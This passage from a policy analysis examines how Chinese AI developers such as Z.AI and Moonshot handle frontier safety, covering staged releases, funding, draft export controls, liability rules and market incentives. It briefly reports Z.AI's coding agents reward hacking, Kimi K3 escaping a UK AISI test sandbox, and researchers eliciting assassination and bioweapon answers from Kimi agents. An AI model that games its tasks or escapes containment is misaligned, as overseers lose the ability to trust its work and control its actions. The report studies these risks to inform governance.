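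Under the fourth, Tang planned to commit resources "on the order of ten billion" to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its decisions. He gave no currency, but Chen, in Inferential Gap, presumes he meant yuan, which would be about $1.5 billion. She also notes that sceptics see few practical results from this field so far, so the plan could cost a lot and do little for safety.

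Z.AI was dealing with its investors that same week. A lock-up, during which early backers had promised not to sell, had just ended, freeing shares worth about HK$41.3 billion. The share price rose 13 per cent instead of falling, as most of the investors who had anchored the listing pledged to keep their shares, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Shares Jump After Lockup Expiry as Investors Signal Support* (2026). On 9 July Z.AI arranged to sell new shares at 13 per cent below the previous day's price, raising HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion). It had already used about 94 per cent of the money from its January listing.

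Z.AI, registered as Knowledge Atlas Technology, published two notices about the sale. The first, *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), listed research, acquisitions and working capital as uses for the money and did not mention safety. The second, *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), came out two days after Tang's letter. In it, the company listed his four priorities and promised to hire more people for safety alignment (making models behave as their developers intend).

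Z.AI had therefore fixed the price before it said anything publicly about safety, which suggests that investors didn't make the pledge a condition of buying. The evidence is weak, though, because the first notice was brief and also left out the other three priorities.

### Why ten billion yuan is not yet safety spending

Z.AI set aside 55 per cent of the proceeds, about $2.2 billion, for research and development and expected to spend it all by the end of 2027. Spending ten billion yuan on interpretability would take roughly two-thirds of that. This seems unlikely, because the same money also has to cover training new models, hiring researchers, renting or buying chips, and repaying chip loans.

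Tang may have had a longer period in mind, though a report carried by the trading platform Webull describes Touch High as a two-year investment. The second notice gives no separate sum for safety. This omission matters because a listed company must account to shareholders for how it uses the proceeds of a share sale, but nobody can hold Tang to a round number in a letter to staff.

Z.AI's latest half-year accounts stop at the end of June, before the letter, so they can't include any of the new spending. Its full-year 2026 results are the first that could include any.

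### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Z.AI's own figures, in the model card *GLM-5.3*, support the warning. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent, slightly more than the best American models in the comparison. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks, it scored 54.4, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 but below the two leading American models, which scored 76.5 and 78.0.

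Z.AI called this skill "emergent", as if it had appeared by itself. Chen considers the word a bit misleading, because Z.AI had added exercises in finding flaws to the model's training. The company was therefore paying for protection against a danger it had helped create. It also stood to profit from the model's cyber skills, which were a new selling point, as KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* observed.

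Coding subscribers got the model straight away, and the weights were due about two weeks later. Z.AI didn't name the security partners who would test the model before then, but it had been working with several security teams in China. Downloaded copies would lack the filter and monitor that ran on Z.AI's servers. For these copies, the company relied on safety training meant to reduce abuse without making the model refuse requests from defenders or students.

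Safety probably accounted for only part of the delay. Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launch, and Chen thinks it spent that time getting the model to run reliably on other companies' systems. If Z.AI needed about as long for the same work, safety added only three days. The fixed date also differs from the approach of Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer whose stages don't automatically end in publishing the weights. Each step depends on test results and whether the outside world is ready.

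Z.AI also launched OpenVuln, which scans open-source code for flaws and helps maintainers report and fix them. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company claimed its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, in software including the core of the Linux operating system. OpenVuln could be the most useful part of the release, because a fix protects people against any attacker, including one using a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3. But two weeks is very little time for maintainers, many of them volunteers, to fix a thousand serious flaws.

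### What came out with the weights

Z.AI released GLM-5.3's weights after about two weeks, roughly on schedule, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model card has results for 16 benchmarks, three of which measure cyber skills. Z.AI published no cyber scores for GLM-5.2. The new cyber scores are dangerous-capability results of a sort, even if Z.AI presented them as achievements.

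The card has no refusal rates, no findings from the security partners and no tests on a tampered copy of the model. Z.AI had delayed the weights to check its safety training, but the card leaves out the most important result, which is whether that training worked. Outsiders can't tell whether Z.AI tested the model carefully and kept the results private, or did a few quick checks and released the weights on the planned date.

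Mistakes would now be hard to correct, since the model's page shows more than 410,000 downloads in a month and 40 compressed or retrained versions.

In August, Chen proposed two early tests of whether Z.AI meant what it said: how much it disclosed about safety when it released the weights, and whether it began hiring many people for interpretability. Based on the model card, Z.AI did poorly on the first. The second is harder to judge because Z.AI named safety alignment as a hiring priority in its July notice without giving a target or the team's current size, so a few new job advertisements wouldn't prove much.

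### What moved Z.AI?

**A more capable model** is the reason Z.AI gave for the delay, and the timing fits. Z.AI had released GLM-5.2 two months earlier without staging the release for safety, and GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high at building attacks. The company had also caught its own coding agents reward hacking, which means finding ways to score well without doing the task properly. Capability explains the July letter less easily, because Tang wrote it a month before the launch, though he could have seen early results.

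**New money** is a better explanation for the promise in the letter than for the delayed release. The company had nearly used up the proceeds of its listing and could hardly have promised ten billion yuan for interpretability without raising more. It made the promise two days after arranging to raise $4 billion. It didn't need that money to delay the weights by two weeks, since subscribers were already paying to use the model.

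**Fear of liability or a damaged reputation** may have played a part. Chen thinks growing evidence of dangerous capabilities probably made Z.AI worry more about legal and reputational risk, but she cites no internal document or interview. Z.AI had a reputation to protect because Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself in July. A large attack using GLM-5.3 a month later would have damaged that reputation. Criticism came quickly even without an attack. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman published a warning about open-weight models with advanced cyber skills.

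**The example of American laboratories** clearly shaped Tang's thinking. In his letter he mentioned warnings from the leaders of American AI companies and American models whose release had been delayed because of their risks. A co-founder of Anthropic started the field of mechanistic interpretability, and OpenAI popularised "superalignment", Tang's term for controlling very advanced AI. But Z.AI copied only part of the American practice. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable cyber models and have set no end date for this requirement, while Z.AI's restrictions lasted about two weeks.

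**Official pressure** could have led Z.AI to wait without anyone ordering it to. In an internal memo, Tang argued that frontier AI should stay open to everyone, at a time when Beijing was considering curbs on the best Chinese open models, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu's founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*. A founder in that position has good reason to show that he can publish weights responsibly. Under the spending rule in the first section, a two-week delay is a small sacrifice if it makes Z.AI more likely to keep its permission to publish weights. Tang also called safety a precondition for the "authorised use" of a powerful technology. Chen points out that the crackdown on technology companies in 2020 and 2021 could explain why he might expect forceful intervention. She doesn't report that any official asked Z.AI to wait.

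**The founders' beliefs** came before everything else on this list. In 2024 Tang and the chief executive, Zhang Peng, took part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign experts. Zhang signed a statement on limits that AI should never cross, and Tang signed one on safety as a global public good. In 2025 Tang co-wrote a paper on keeping superhuman AI under control. Their interest looks sincere, but the company failed to keep a safety promise it made in 2024, so belief alone wasn't enough to get the work done.

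The founders' beliefs probably made Z.AI more willing than its rivals to act, and changes in 2026 then led it to act. The more capable model is the most likely reason for the staged release, and the new money is the most likely reason for the size of the research plan. These inferences rest on timing and could be wrong, because all the changes came within about five weeks and Tang hasn't explained how much each mattered.

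### Moonshot's review

Moonshot's trouble came from outside, when researchers got Kimi's agents to give the answers about assassinations and biological weapons that Mint reported.

According to the Reuters report in Asharq Al-Awsat, *Chinese Startup Moonshot's AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*, the American research firm Frontier Security found that Kimi K3 had got out of a sandbox developed by UK AISI and reached outside information during a separate cybersecurity test. Testers usually run a model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, to block its access to such information. Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

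The sandbox incident is poor evidence that Moonshot neglected safety. The model escaped through a mistake in the sandbox's configuration and caused no direct harm, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox*. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported similar incidents with their own models, though K3 differed in that anyone could download it. Frontier Security warned that other strong models with the same access would probably find the same way out.

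Moonshot's review is much harder to assess than Z.AI's release. Mint explains what prompted the review but not its scope, who carried it out or what, if anything, it changed, so it could have been anything from a fortnight's work by two engineers to a complete rebuilding of Moonshot's safety training. The late October item in Concordia AI's newsletter about Kimi curbing cyber offence suggests that Moonshot changed something, though not necessarily because of the review.

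It is also unclear which kind of safety the review was meant to improve. Biological weapons are a frontier safety concern, but instructions for an assassination would also get a developer into trouble under China's content rules. If Moonshot was mainly worried about its regulator, it could have solved the problem by improving the filter on its own service, without changing downloaded copies.

Bad publicity is the most likely cause. Independent researchers had already found that Kimi K2.5 gave riskier answers than leading American models to questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Chen wrote in May that the study got little attention in the Chinese press and no response from Moonshot. The company did act on the later findings, which were easier to turn into a headline.

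Other things had also changed. K3 was more capable than K2.5, and government testers had shown that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyber attacks. Moonshot was planning to list its shares in early 2027, which gave it a reason to avoid a scandal. It had also raised new money, but a review of this kind costs so little that the money is unlikely to have been decisive. The founders' beliefs and the American example may have mattered, but there is less evidence of either than at Z.AI.

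### Developers that did not wait

When Z.AI launched GLM-5.3, Chen knew of no other Chinese developer that had explicitly staged a release because of safety concerns. If money or a capable model were enough to make a developer delay releasing its weights, we would expect others to have done so too. The table compares developers on staged release, money and cyber skill, using the CyberGym scores that Z.AI published.

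| Developer | Source of money | CyberGym score | Known staged release for safety by mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | $4 billion share sale in July | 84.5 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Large outside funding rounds in 2026 | 83.3 | No |
| Moonshot | Funding round at a $50 billion valuation | 80.0 | No |
| Alibaba | Older businesses | 78.5 | No |
| MiniMax | $2.1 billion from shares and bonds in July | Not listed | No |

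MiniMax is the closest financial match to Z.AI. It raised new funds in the same month, its early investors' lock-up ended at about the same time, and its adjusted losses were almost identical. Its founder, Yan Junjie, published an internal letter the day before Tang's, in which he went "all in" on the company and on artificial general intelligence, according to Webull. Yet MiniMax had announced no comparable staged release by mid-August. It raised $2.1 billion, about half as much as Z.AI, but that would easily pay for two weeks of testing. New money and nervous shareholders were therefore not enough to bring about a staged release.

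DeepSeek is the closest match to Z.AI on capability. It scored 1.2 points lower, a difference of about 18 tasks out of 1,507, which could easily be chance. It also had money and a founder with unusual freedom from his investors. Mint reports that DeepSeek recommends limiting agents' permissions, isolating complex tasks and having a person approve important operations. The advice is sensible, but it leaves much of the work to whoever runs the agent.

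The comparison with DeepSeek is imperfect, because CyberGym measures whether a model can find flaws, and GLM-5.3 had improved most at turning flaws into attacks. If DeepSeek's model was much weaker at that, its managers had less reason to wait. DeepSeek may also have done more in private than Z.AI did in public. Even so, a high score on a well-known cyber test wasn't enough to make a Chinese developer delay.

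Founders' beliefs, reputation and the wish to head off regulation remain possible differences between Z.AI and the rest, but two cases are too few to show which of them mattered. There are at least six plausible causes, and several were present in both companies. The two companies also did different things, one before any known harm and the other after bad publicity, so what explains the first may not explain the second. Both stand out because they acted publicly, and a developer that felt the same pressures but did nothing, or acted quietly, would be easy to miss.

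Z.AI's next flagship should be more informative, because the company's shares had collapsed by late November. In July its share price was high and it had just raised $4 billion. If Z.AI still delays the next set of weights, and this time publishes what its testers found, a high share price can't have been essential. If it drops the delay even though the new model is better at building attacks, the model's capability will look like a weaker reason for delay than it did in August.

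## Would Chinese rules on dangerous capabilities work where promises have not?

Binding rules would probably make Chinese developers do more on safety than promises have, if a launch or an export depends on a test result. The best evidence comes from autumn 2026, when three developers cut back their models' cyber capabilities or kept their weights private soon after Beijing drafted an export ban. But the draft doesn't appear to cover help with biological weapons, and it gives developers some reasons to run poor tests.

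### Two sets of promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies signed commitments on frontier safety. They promised to test their models for severe risks, to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Each also promised to publish a frontier safety policy, which commits a developer to specific precautions if a model reaches defined levels of dangerous capability.

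Zhipu, now Z.AI, was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, although the organisers had approached others (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). MiniMax and another start-up, 01.AI, joined later. Zhang and colleagues cite a December 2025 count in which none of the three had published a policy. Eight of the 20 signatories lacked one, apparently including these three, so some foreign companies broke the promise too. Z.AI confirmed in 2026 that it still had none.

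The Chinese counterpart is the *anquan* pledge of December 2024, which 17 companies signed, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek. The AI Industry Alliance of China, which works under the industry ministry's guidance, organised it. The signatories promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Singer found that much of the wording was close to the Seoul text, but that the pledge had no red lines, or levels of danger at which a company would have to stop. He suggests red lines looked too restrictive while the government wanted to show its support for AI. A revised version in July 2025 called for more assessment of misuse "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

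Signatories have published little to show that they kept these promises. A Concordia AI survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack capabilities, but it didn't release the findings.

Promises like these do little to change what a developer would spend under the rule in the first section. In that section's invented example, a test programme cost the developer 25 million yuan and saved it 2 million. A promise to run the programme would change the developer's decision only if breaking it cost at least another 23 million yuan in lost customers, fines or official displeasure. Z.AI and MiniMax broke their promises and later raised billions of dollars from investors.

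A developer may back out of even a sincere promise when its rivals don't wait. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems.

The Chinese pledge could still matter as a basis for later regulation. The same alliance produced recommendations and a voluntary pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer says the recommendations laid the groundwork for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

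### Adding dangerous-capability tests to the filing

Zhang and colleagues propose making frontier safety a condition of launch. A public chatbot already needs certain documents and a content test, and they would add a frontier safety policy and a set of catastrophic-risk tests. The policy would have to list at least several danger levels above the model's current abilities and what the developer would do on reaching each. Regulators could set those levels themselves or let developers set them. Regulators could also require developers to use an existing set of tests from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute.

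The proposal builds on China's disaster management system, which has four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. A safety policy belongs to the prevention phase because the developer chooses its precautions before it needs them. Repeated tests belong to the monitoring phase, and Zhang and colleagues compare them to the seismic readings used for earthquake warnings. A national emergency plan from February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Presenting the proposal as an extension of this system could help it politically, since Singer finds that governance concepts last longer in China when officials can trace them to Chinese origins.

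An early text of the content standard, from February 2024, is also a precedent. It included an instruction for developers to pay close attention to long-term risks, and mentioned self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. But the standard now in force doesn't list help with weapons or cyber attacks among its 31 risks.

A filing requirement can be a strong incentive when it can delay a release. In 2023, companies held up model releases for three to six months while regulators wrote the first generative AI rules and worked through the first approvals, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. At the invented example's 1.5 million yuan a day, such a delay would cost 135 million to 270 million yuan. A developer would pay 25 million yuan for tests to avoid that. Sheehan says approval has since become more like registration,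 though it still takes many hours of staff time, mostly spent on content.

A developer doesn't need a filing to publish weights, so it could submit a filing for a modest chatbot and release a more dangerous model for download. To close this gap, regulators would have to require the tests before a developer publishes weights as well as before it launches a service.

### One capability from test to report

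A model policy that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for unacceptable risk. Suppose a developer applied these to ExploitBench, which measures the ability to turn a software flaw into a working attack, and set its yellow line at 40 per cent and its red line at 70. These thresholds are invented, but the scores below are real.

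1. **Test.** During training and again before launch, the developer runs the tasks on a version of the model without refusals, gives it the tools an attacker would have, and allows several attempts.
2. **Threshold.** Z.AI's GLM-5.2, at 24 per cent, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, at 32, stay below the yellow line. GLM-5.3 crosses it at 54. The two leading American models, at 77 and 78, cross the red line.
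3. **Precaution.** Above the yellow line, the developer runs the model only on its own servers, monitors it for misuse and gives defenders early access. Above the red line, it doesn't publish the weights at all.
4. **Report.** The developer includes the results and its precautions in the filing, and the regulator decides whether the launch can go ahead. If somebody later misuses the model seriously, the developer reports that too.

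Z.AI voluntarily did some of this in August 2026, but it set the release date before it had the results. This policy would make the release date depend on the results.

It is harder to say what would allow a developer to publish weights above the yellow line. Refusals are a poor safeguard because people who download a model can easily remove them. The few precautions that still work on a downloaded copy are keeping dangerous material out of training and delaying release until defenders have fixed the flaws the model can find.

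Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such policies work less well against dangers nobody thought to test for, and that the policies depend on good tests, sensible thresholds and companies keeping their word.

### What foreign laws have changed so far

California, New York and the European Union have already put frontier safety policies into law or official guidance. The table is based on Zhang and colleagues' account.

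| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Published in July 2025 |
| Legal force | Binding on large developers | Binding on large developers | Voluntary, but one way to show compliance with the binding AI Act |
| Main duty | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks | Nearly identical | Adopt a framework with risk tiers, at least one above what current models can do |
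| Fastest incident report | 24 hours, if people face imminent death or serious injury | 72 hours | Two days, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million | Up to $3 million for repeat violations | Set by the AI Act, not the Code |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. New York's maximum is about 20 million yuan. Even if that fine were certain, skipping the tests would cost the developer in the invented example 22 million yuan, compared with 25 million for running them.

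There is no good evidence yet that any of the three laws has raised safety spending. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, before either American law took effect, and Anthropic published its first in 2023. Some companies may have acted because they expected the laws, but the laws largely codified what the leading companies were already doing.

SB 53 also didn't stop Anthropic from weakening its policy less than two months after the law took effect. The law requires a developer to follow its own framework, so a developer can weaken its framework and still comply. xAI still got a D for its safety framework in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, which used evidence from the law's first five months. RAISE isn't in force yet, and enforcement of the EU's rules for the most capable models began only in August.

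China couldn't simply copy the scope of SB 53. The law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The largest Chinese models had used about a fifth of that by October 2026. A Chinese rule with the same threshold would have missed all of the country's models released so far, including Kimi K3, which completed a simulated attack on a company network. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover more of the dangerous models, though capabilities are harder to measure than computing operations.

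Beijing has one advantage over California because its regulators can keep a product off the market. After the rules on human-like AI services, some major platforms suspended their role-play agents for review, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. Those rules address emotional harm, but the suspensions show that Chinese companies will withdraw a feature to comply.

### The draft export ban

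On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposal is the closest Beijing has come to a binding rule on dangerous capabilities. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, its banned category includes AI that is highly successful at writing and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping sandboxes or copying itself.

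Other frontier models would need an export licence if they had at least 2 trillion parameters, took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, or ranked in the world's top ten on some measure. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that a commerce ministry spokesperson gave safety reasons, including the risk that criminals or hostile groups could use the technology to attack critical infrastructure.

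Under the ban, developers would need to test their models for dangerous capabilities in cyber attack and some kinds of loss of control, because whether the ban covers a model depends on how often it succeeds at such tasks. None of the AI categories Colville lists is about help with biological weapons.

Developers changed their releases before the rule was final, a faster and wider response than either set of promises produced. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson report three cases from the weeks after the draft. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba released its newest flagship model without publishing the weights.

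The timing doesn't prove that the draft was the cause. In October the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, which gave every developer of open models a reason to worry. Moonshot had already received bad publicity, and Alibaba keeps some models closed for business reasons. In November Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.

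Z.AI staged its release in August, two months before the draft. But officials had been privately discussing restrictions since June, and Z.AI was one of the companies involved, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026). The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable models inside China. Z.AI may therefore have been trying to prevent a rule it knew was under discussion.

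Moonshot's changes also did less than they might appear to. It removed dangerous cyber material from its training data, yet its model scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark, according to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such material strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but can't eliminate the risk. A regulator who tested the finished model might therefore have objected to work that would have passed a check of the training data alone.

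The draft could also make some developers less careful:

- It exempts weights that are already public, so developers have a reason to hurry out large models before the rule is final, as ChinaTalk points out. Hurrying leaves less time for tests.
- A developer could avoid the size threshold by building a model just under 2 trillion parameters, which might be no less dangerous.
- Safety performance is one of the top-ten measures, so a developer could bring its model under licensing by making it unusually safe.
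- High cyber scores would become a liability. In August Z.AI advertised GLM-5.3's cyber scores. Under the ban, a developer would prefer a low score, and the cheapest way to get one is to test half-heartedly.

The last problem would affect any rule under which a bad result has consequences for the developer, including the proposal by Zhang and colleagues. A regulator can limit the problem by repeating some of the tests itself.

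### How far will Beijing limit open weights?

In late 2026 only part of the export scheme was in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including transfers already under way. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to publishing weights. The licences and bans were still in draft when Ding and Anderson reported on them in November. Public consultation on them ran until 15 November (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

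The commerce ministry has promised streamlined procedures for exports involving open-source AI, such as automatic licensing. A licence that a developer can get just by filling in a form gives it no reason to spend on safety. If officials ask for cyber test results first, licensing becomes a release test for weights, which the filing has never been. An outright ban on the most dangerous models would be stricter than either. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through a programming interface, because the draft does not restrict such access, but the developer could at least monitor them.

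Beijing has good reasons to regulate open models lightly. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* explains that they win goodwill for China, attract investors and staff to its start-ups, and undercut expensive American products. In a July speech in Shanghai, Xi Jinping urged his audience to seize the opportunity to encourage open source, though he also warned about AI. The state planning agency said in November that it would keep encouraging open development until 2030.

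A compromise would be to regulate models according to how dangerous they are. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes signs that Beijing may do this. Developers could then still publish most open models freely, and only the few in the top tier would face tests. According to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who follows technology policy at the research firm, thinks only a major security incident could change Beijing's calculation on open weights.

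### A general AI law

China still had no national AI law in early November 2026, Caixin reported. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on a basic and comprehensive law and on safety standards for the whole life cycle of an AI system. If those standards covered development, they could apply to models that companies use internally before any launch.

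Wang also said developers and operators must disclose safety risks, incidents and security flaws, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*. Transition periods and trial schemes for particular industries would ease the burden.

Wang's promise had no date, and the government's legislative plans had already mentioned an AI law in 2023 and 2024. AI Safety in China reports that Zhang Linghan, the lead author of one expert draft, has since argued that the plans point towards changing many laws rather than rushing to pass a single one.

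Scholars have written several drafts that legislators could use. One from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would make providers assess risks before and during deployment. Another, which CSET translated, would require developers to assess and explain safety risks and to set up human supervision and audits. An updated expert draft added protection for whistleblowers, according to AI Safety in China. That could help a good deal when companies comply only on paper, because an employee who saw managers cancel a test could report it safely. A group at Nanjing University published a short statement of principles in April 2026 and left the details to later rules.

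The same planning agency is responsible for spreading AI through the economy. At the November news conference, its officials promised that until 2030 they would deepen the "AI Plus" programme, which promotes the use of AI across industries, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). Officials who have to meet adoption targets won't welcome a law that delays new models. But a narrow law, which required tests only for the few most capable models, would barely affect those targets. A factory that uses AI to inspect parts doesn't need a model that can break into networks, and it could still use an older one.

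### Liability for harm

China has moved further on liability than on a general law. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published a 24-point opinion on AI disputes, which Vedomosti's *Пекин приручает ИИ* (2026) describes as the country's first comprehensive set of judicial rules on the subject. The opinion carries weight in the legal system, though it isn't a law.

In late November the National Data Administration published a draft that would tie an AI company's liability to its precautions. According to etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則* (2026), a company that obeyed the law and took reasonable and necessary measures could cite this to reduce or escape liability, while one that didn't would be liable for the harm.

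This could encourage testing more than simply raising liability would. In the first section's example, the test programme cut the chance of an incident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Suppose a developer would bear 1 billion yuan of the damage if it had skipped the tests, but only 200 million if it had run them. Without the tests, it expects to lose 2 per cent of 1 billion, or 20 million. With them, it expects to lose 1 per cent of 200 million, or 2 million. The tests save it 18 million yuan, compared with 10 million if it bore 1 billion either way. That doesn't cover a programme costing 25 million, but it easily covers the 6.5 million a developer would pay if several shared the programme.

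The result depends on what courts count as reasonable. If they accepted compliance with the content rules as enough, a developer could get the lower liability without any dangerous-capability tests, and the tests would save it only 2 million yuan. The draft mentions content that endangers national security or the public interest, privacy, copyright and "mainstream values", so the drafters may well have had content filters in mind. Courts can apply these liability rules only if victims can trace the harm to a particular model, which is difficult when the attacker used a downloaded copy.

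### Who would check the results?

A developer could satisfy most of these measures on paper by writing vague thresholds, choosing easy tests and filing a report that looks good. Jonas Schuett, whose work Zhang and colleagues cite, argues that the high cost of pausing development gives companies a strong incentive to comply superficially. He wants developers to have internal auditors, and other researchers propose reviews by outside bodies.

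Chinese regulators have some technical help for such checks. In its 2025 test of 15 Chinese models, CAICT rated two as high risk, and one of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code. That is much closer to testing for dangerous capabilities than counting banned phrases is. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests also cover biological risks and loss of control. Sheehan thinks the regulatory system China built for content could take on AI-enabled cyber attacks about as smoothly as any country's.

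These bodies may not be able to keep up. Nine developers release new models every few weeks, and a careful cyber or biology test takes specialists far longer than checking answers about politics. Xue Lan, who chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, co-wrote an article arguing that bureaucratic regulators are inherently limited in their ability to respond to rapid technological change. Regulators could concentrate on the few models above a yellow line, but they would have to trust developers' own results to identify them.

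Secrecy makes this trust harder to justify. SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks, so outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it did. Zhang and colleagues would have developers report their test results, but don't say the results should be public, and CAICT kept most of its own results anonymous. A regulator can still use private results to stop a launch, but other developers can't learn from the mistakes they reveal, and foreign users who have already downloaded the model get no warning.

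Compulsory incident reports would help with both problems if somebody passed the information on. Under the EU Code, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, so developers risk less by being honest. Developers would also need a duty to monitor for misuse, because a developer that never looks for it has nothing to report. Schaefer expects the Chinese state to be the bigger obstacle. Based on its handling of covid-19, she thinks it would respond to a major incident by closing itself off rather than sharing what had happened.

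## Can customers, investors, insurers and public ratings make safety pay?

Customers and investors already give Chinese developers reasons to protect data and keep their services reliable, but there is much less evidence that they reward frontier safety. Most of the people a dangerous model could hurt are neither the developer's customers nor its investors, so customers and investors can rationally ignore the danger. Public procurement and insurance could address this problem, but both would need help from the state.

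### Customers

A private buyer has good reason to pay for some kinds of safety and very little reason to pay for others.

| What a buyer might ask for | Who suffers without it | Would a private buyer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Data security | The buyer and its customers | Yes |
| Reliable answers | The buyer and its customers | Yes |
| Resistance to hijacking | The buyer and its customers | Probably |
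| Refusal to build cyber attacks | Mostly strangers | Rarely |
| Refusal to help with biological weapons | Mostly strangers | Rarely |

Some customers even want fewer refusals, as Hugging Face did when it turned to GLM-5.2.

Chinese companies spend money on securing AI systems. The Chinese consultancy 数世咨询 found that demand for products that protect large models began to surge in 2025, mainly because buyers had to comply with regulations. It expects business needs to become a second motive. The consultancy based its work on interviews with security vendors, who have an interest in predicting growth.

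Developers need not receive much of this money, because the vendors sell protection for systems that companies build on top of a model. A bank, for example, can buy a filter for its chatbot without asking whether anyone tested if the underlying model would help with biological weapons.

The developers' sales material has a similar emphasis. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, published a white paper for customers, *生成式AI安全白皮书* (2025), with chapters on regulatory compliance, data privacy, certifications and technical safeguards. It argues that companies need to manage data, permissions and compliance audits together once they use models in work such as customer service and risk control. The choice of subjects may reflect what customers ask about.

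Z.AI's customers may also have become less able to demand safety evidence. Installing models on customers' own machines used to bring in more than 80 per cent of its revenue, according to GF Securities' *智谱（02513.HK）*, and internet and technology companies made up over half of that business from 2022 to 2024. Those companies can negotiate contracts and have engineers who can read a test report. Z.AI now earns most of its money from online access, and a programmer who buys a coding subscription usually accepts the standard terms.

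Governments have a better reason than private buyers to ask about frontier safety, because they have to deal with the consequences of an attack on their citizens. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that governments include safety audits in their purchasing requirements, with the strictest rules for uses such as health and defence. They also recommend requiring developers to hold insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

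A Chinese procurement rule along these lines would need to specify at least:

- which version of the model the evidence applies to, since a developer could test one version and deliver another;
- dangerous-capability tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, with an outside body running or checking them;
- a duty to report serious incidents and to test again after major updates.

A rule that asked only for "a safe and reliable model" would probably lead developers to get more of the content tests and privacy certificates they already have. The rule should also cover every model a developer releases, because otherwise the developer could sell a carefully tested model to ministries and publish the weights of a more dangerous one.

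The contracts would have to be fairly large to change a developer's decision. In the first section's invented example, a contract that depended on the test programme had to bring in just over 23 million yuan of profit. At the margin Z.AI earned online in early 2026, that profit would require roughly 95 million yuan of sales, about a tenth of the company's revenue for the half-year. One hospital is unlikely to spend that much on a model, but purchases covered by a rule for all central government bodies could easily reach that total.

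### Investors

Companies use a prospectus to warn investors about risks to their money. Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) told investors to consider its risk factors carefully before buying shares. Harm to third parties matters in such a list only if it could also hurt the company, for example through a lawsuit or a ban.

MiniMax, for example, disclosed a copyright lawsuit among the risk factors in its listing documents. Film studios including Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had sued the company in California, alleging that its video service, Hailuo AI, infringed their copyright by producing images of well-known characters. A studio can recognise its own characters and pay for lawyers, whereas the victims of a cyber attack may never learn which model the attacker used.

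The Hong Kong exchange also requires companies to report each year on environmental, social and governance matters. Its reporting code covers product responsibility, including recalls, complaints and customer privacy. A developer can report on all of these without having run a dangerous-capability test.

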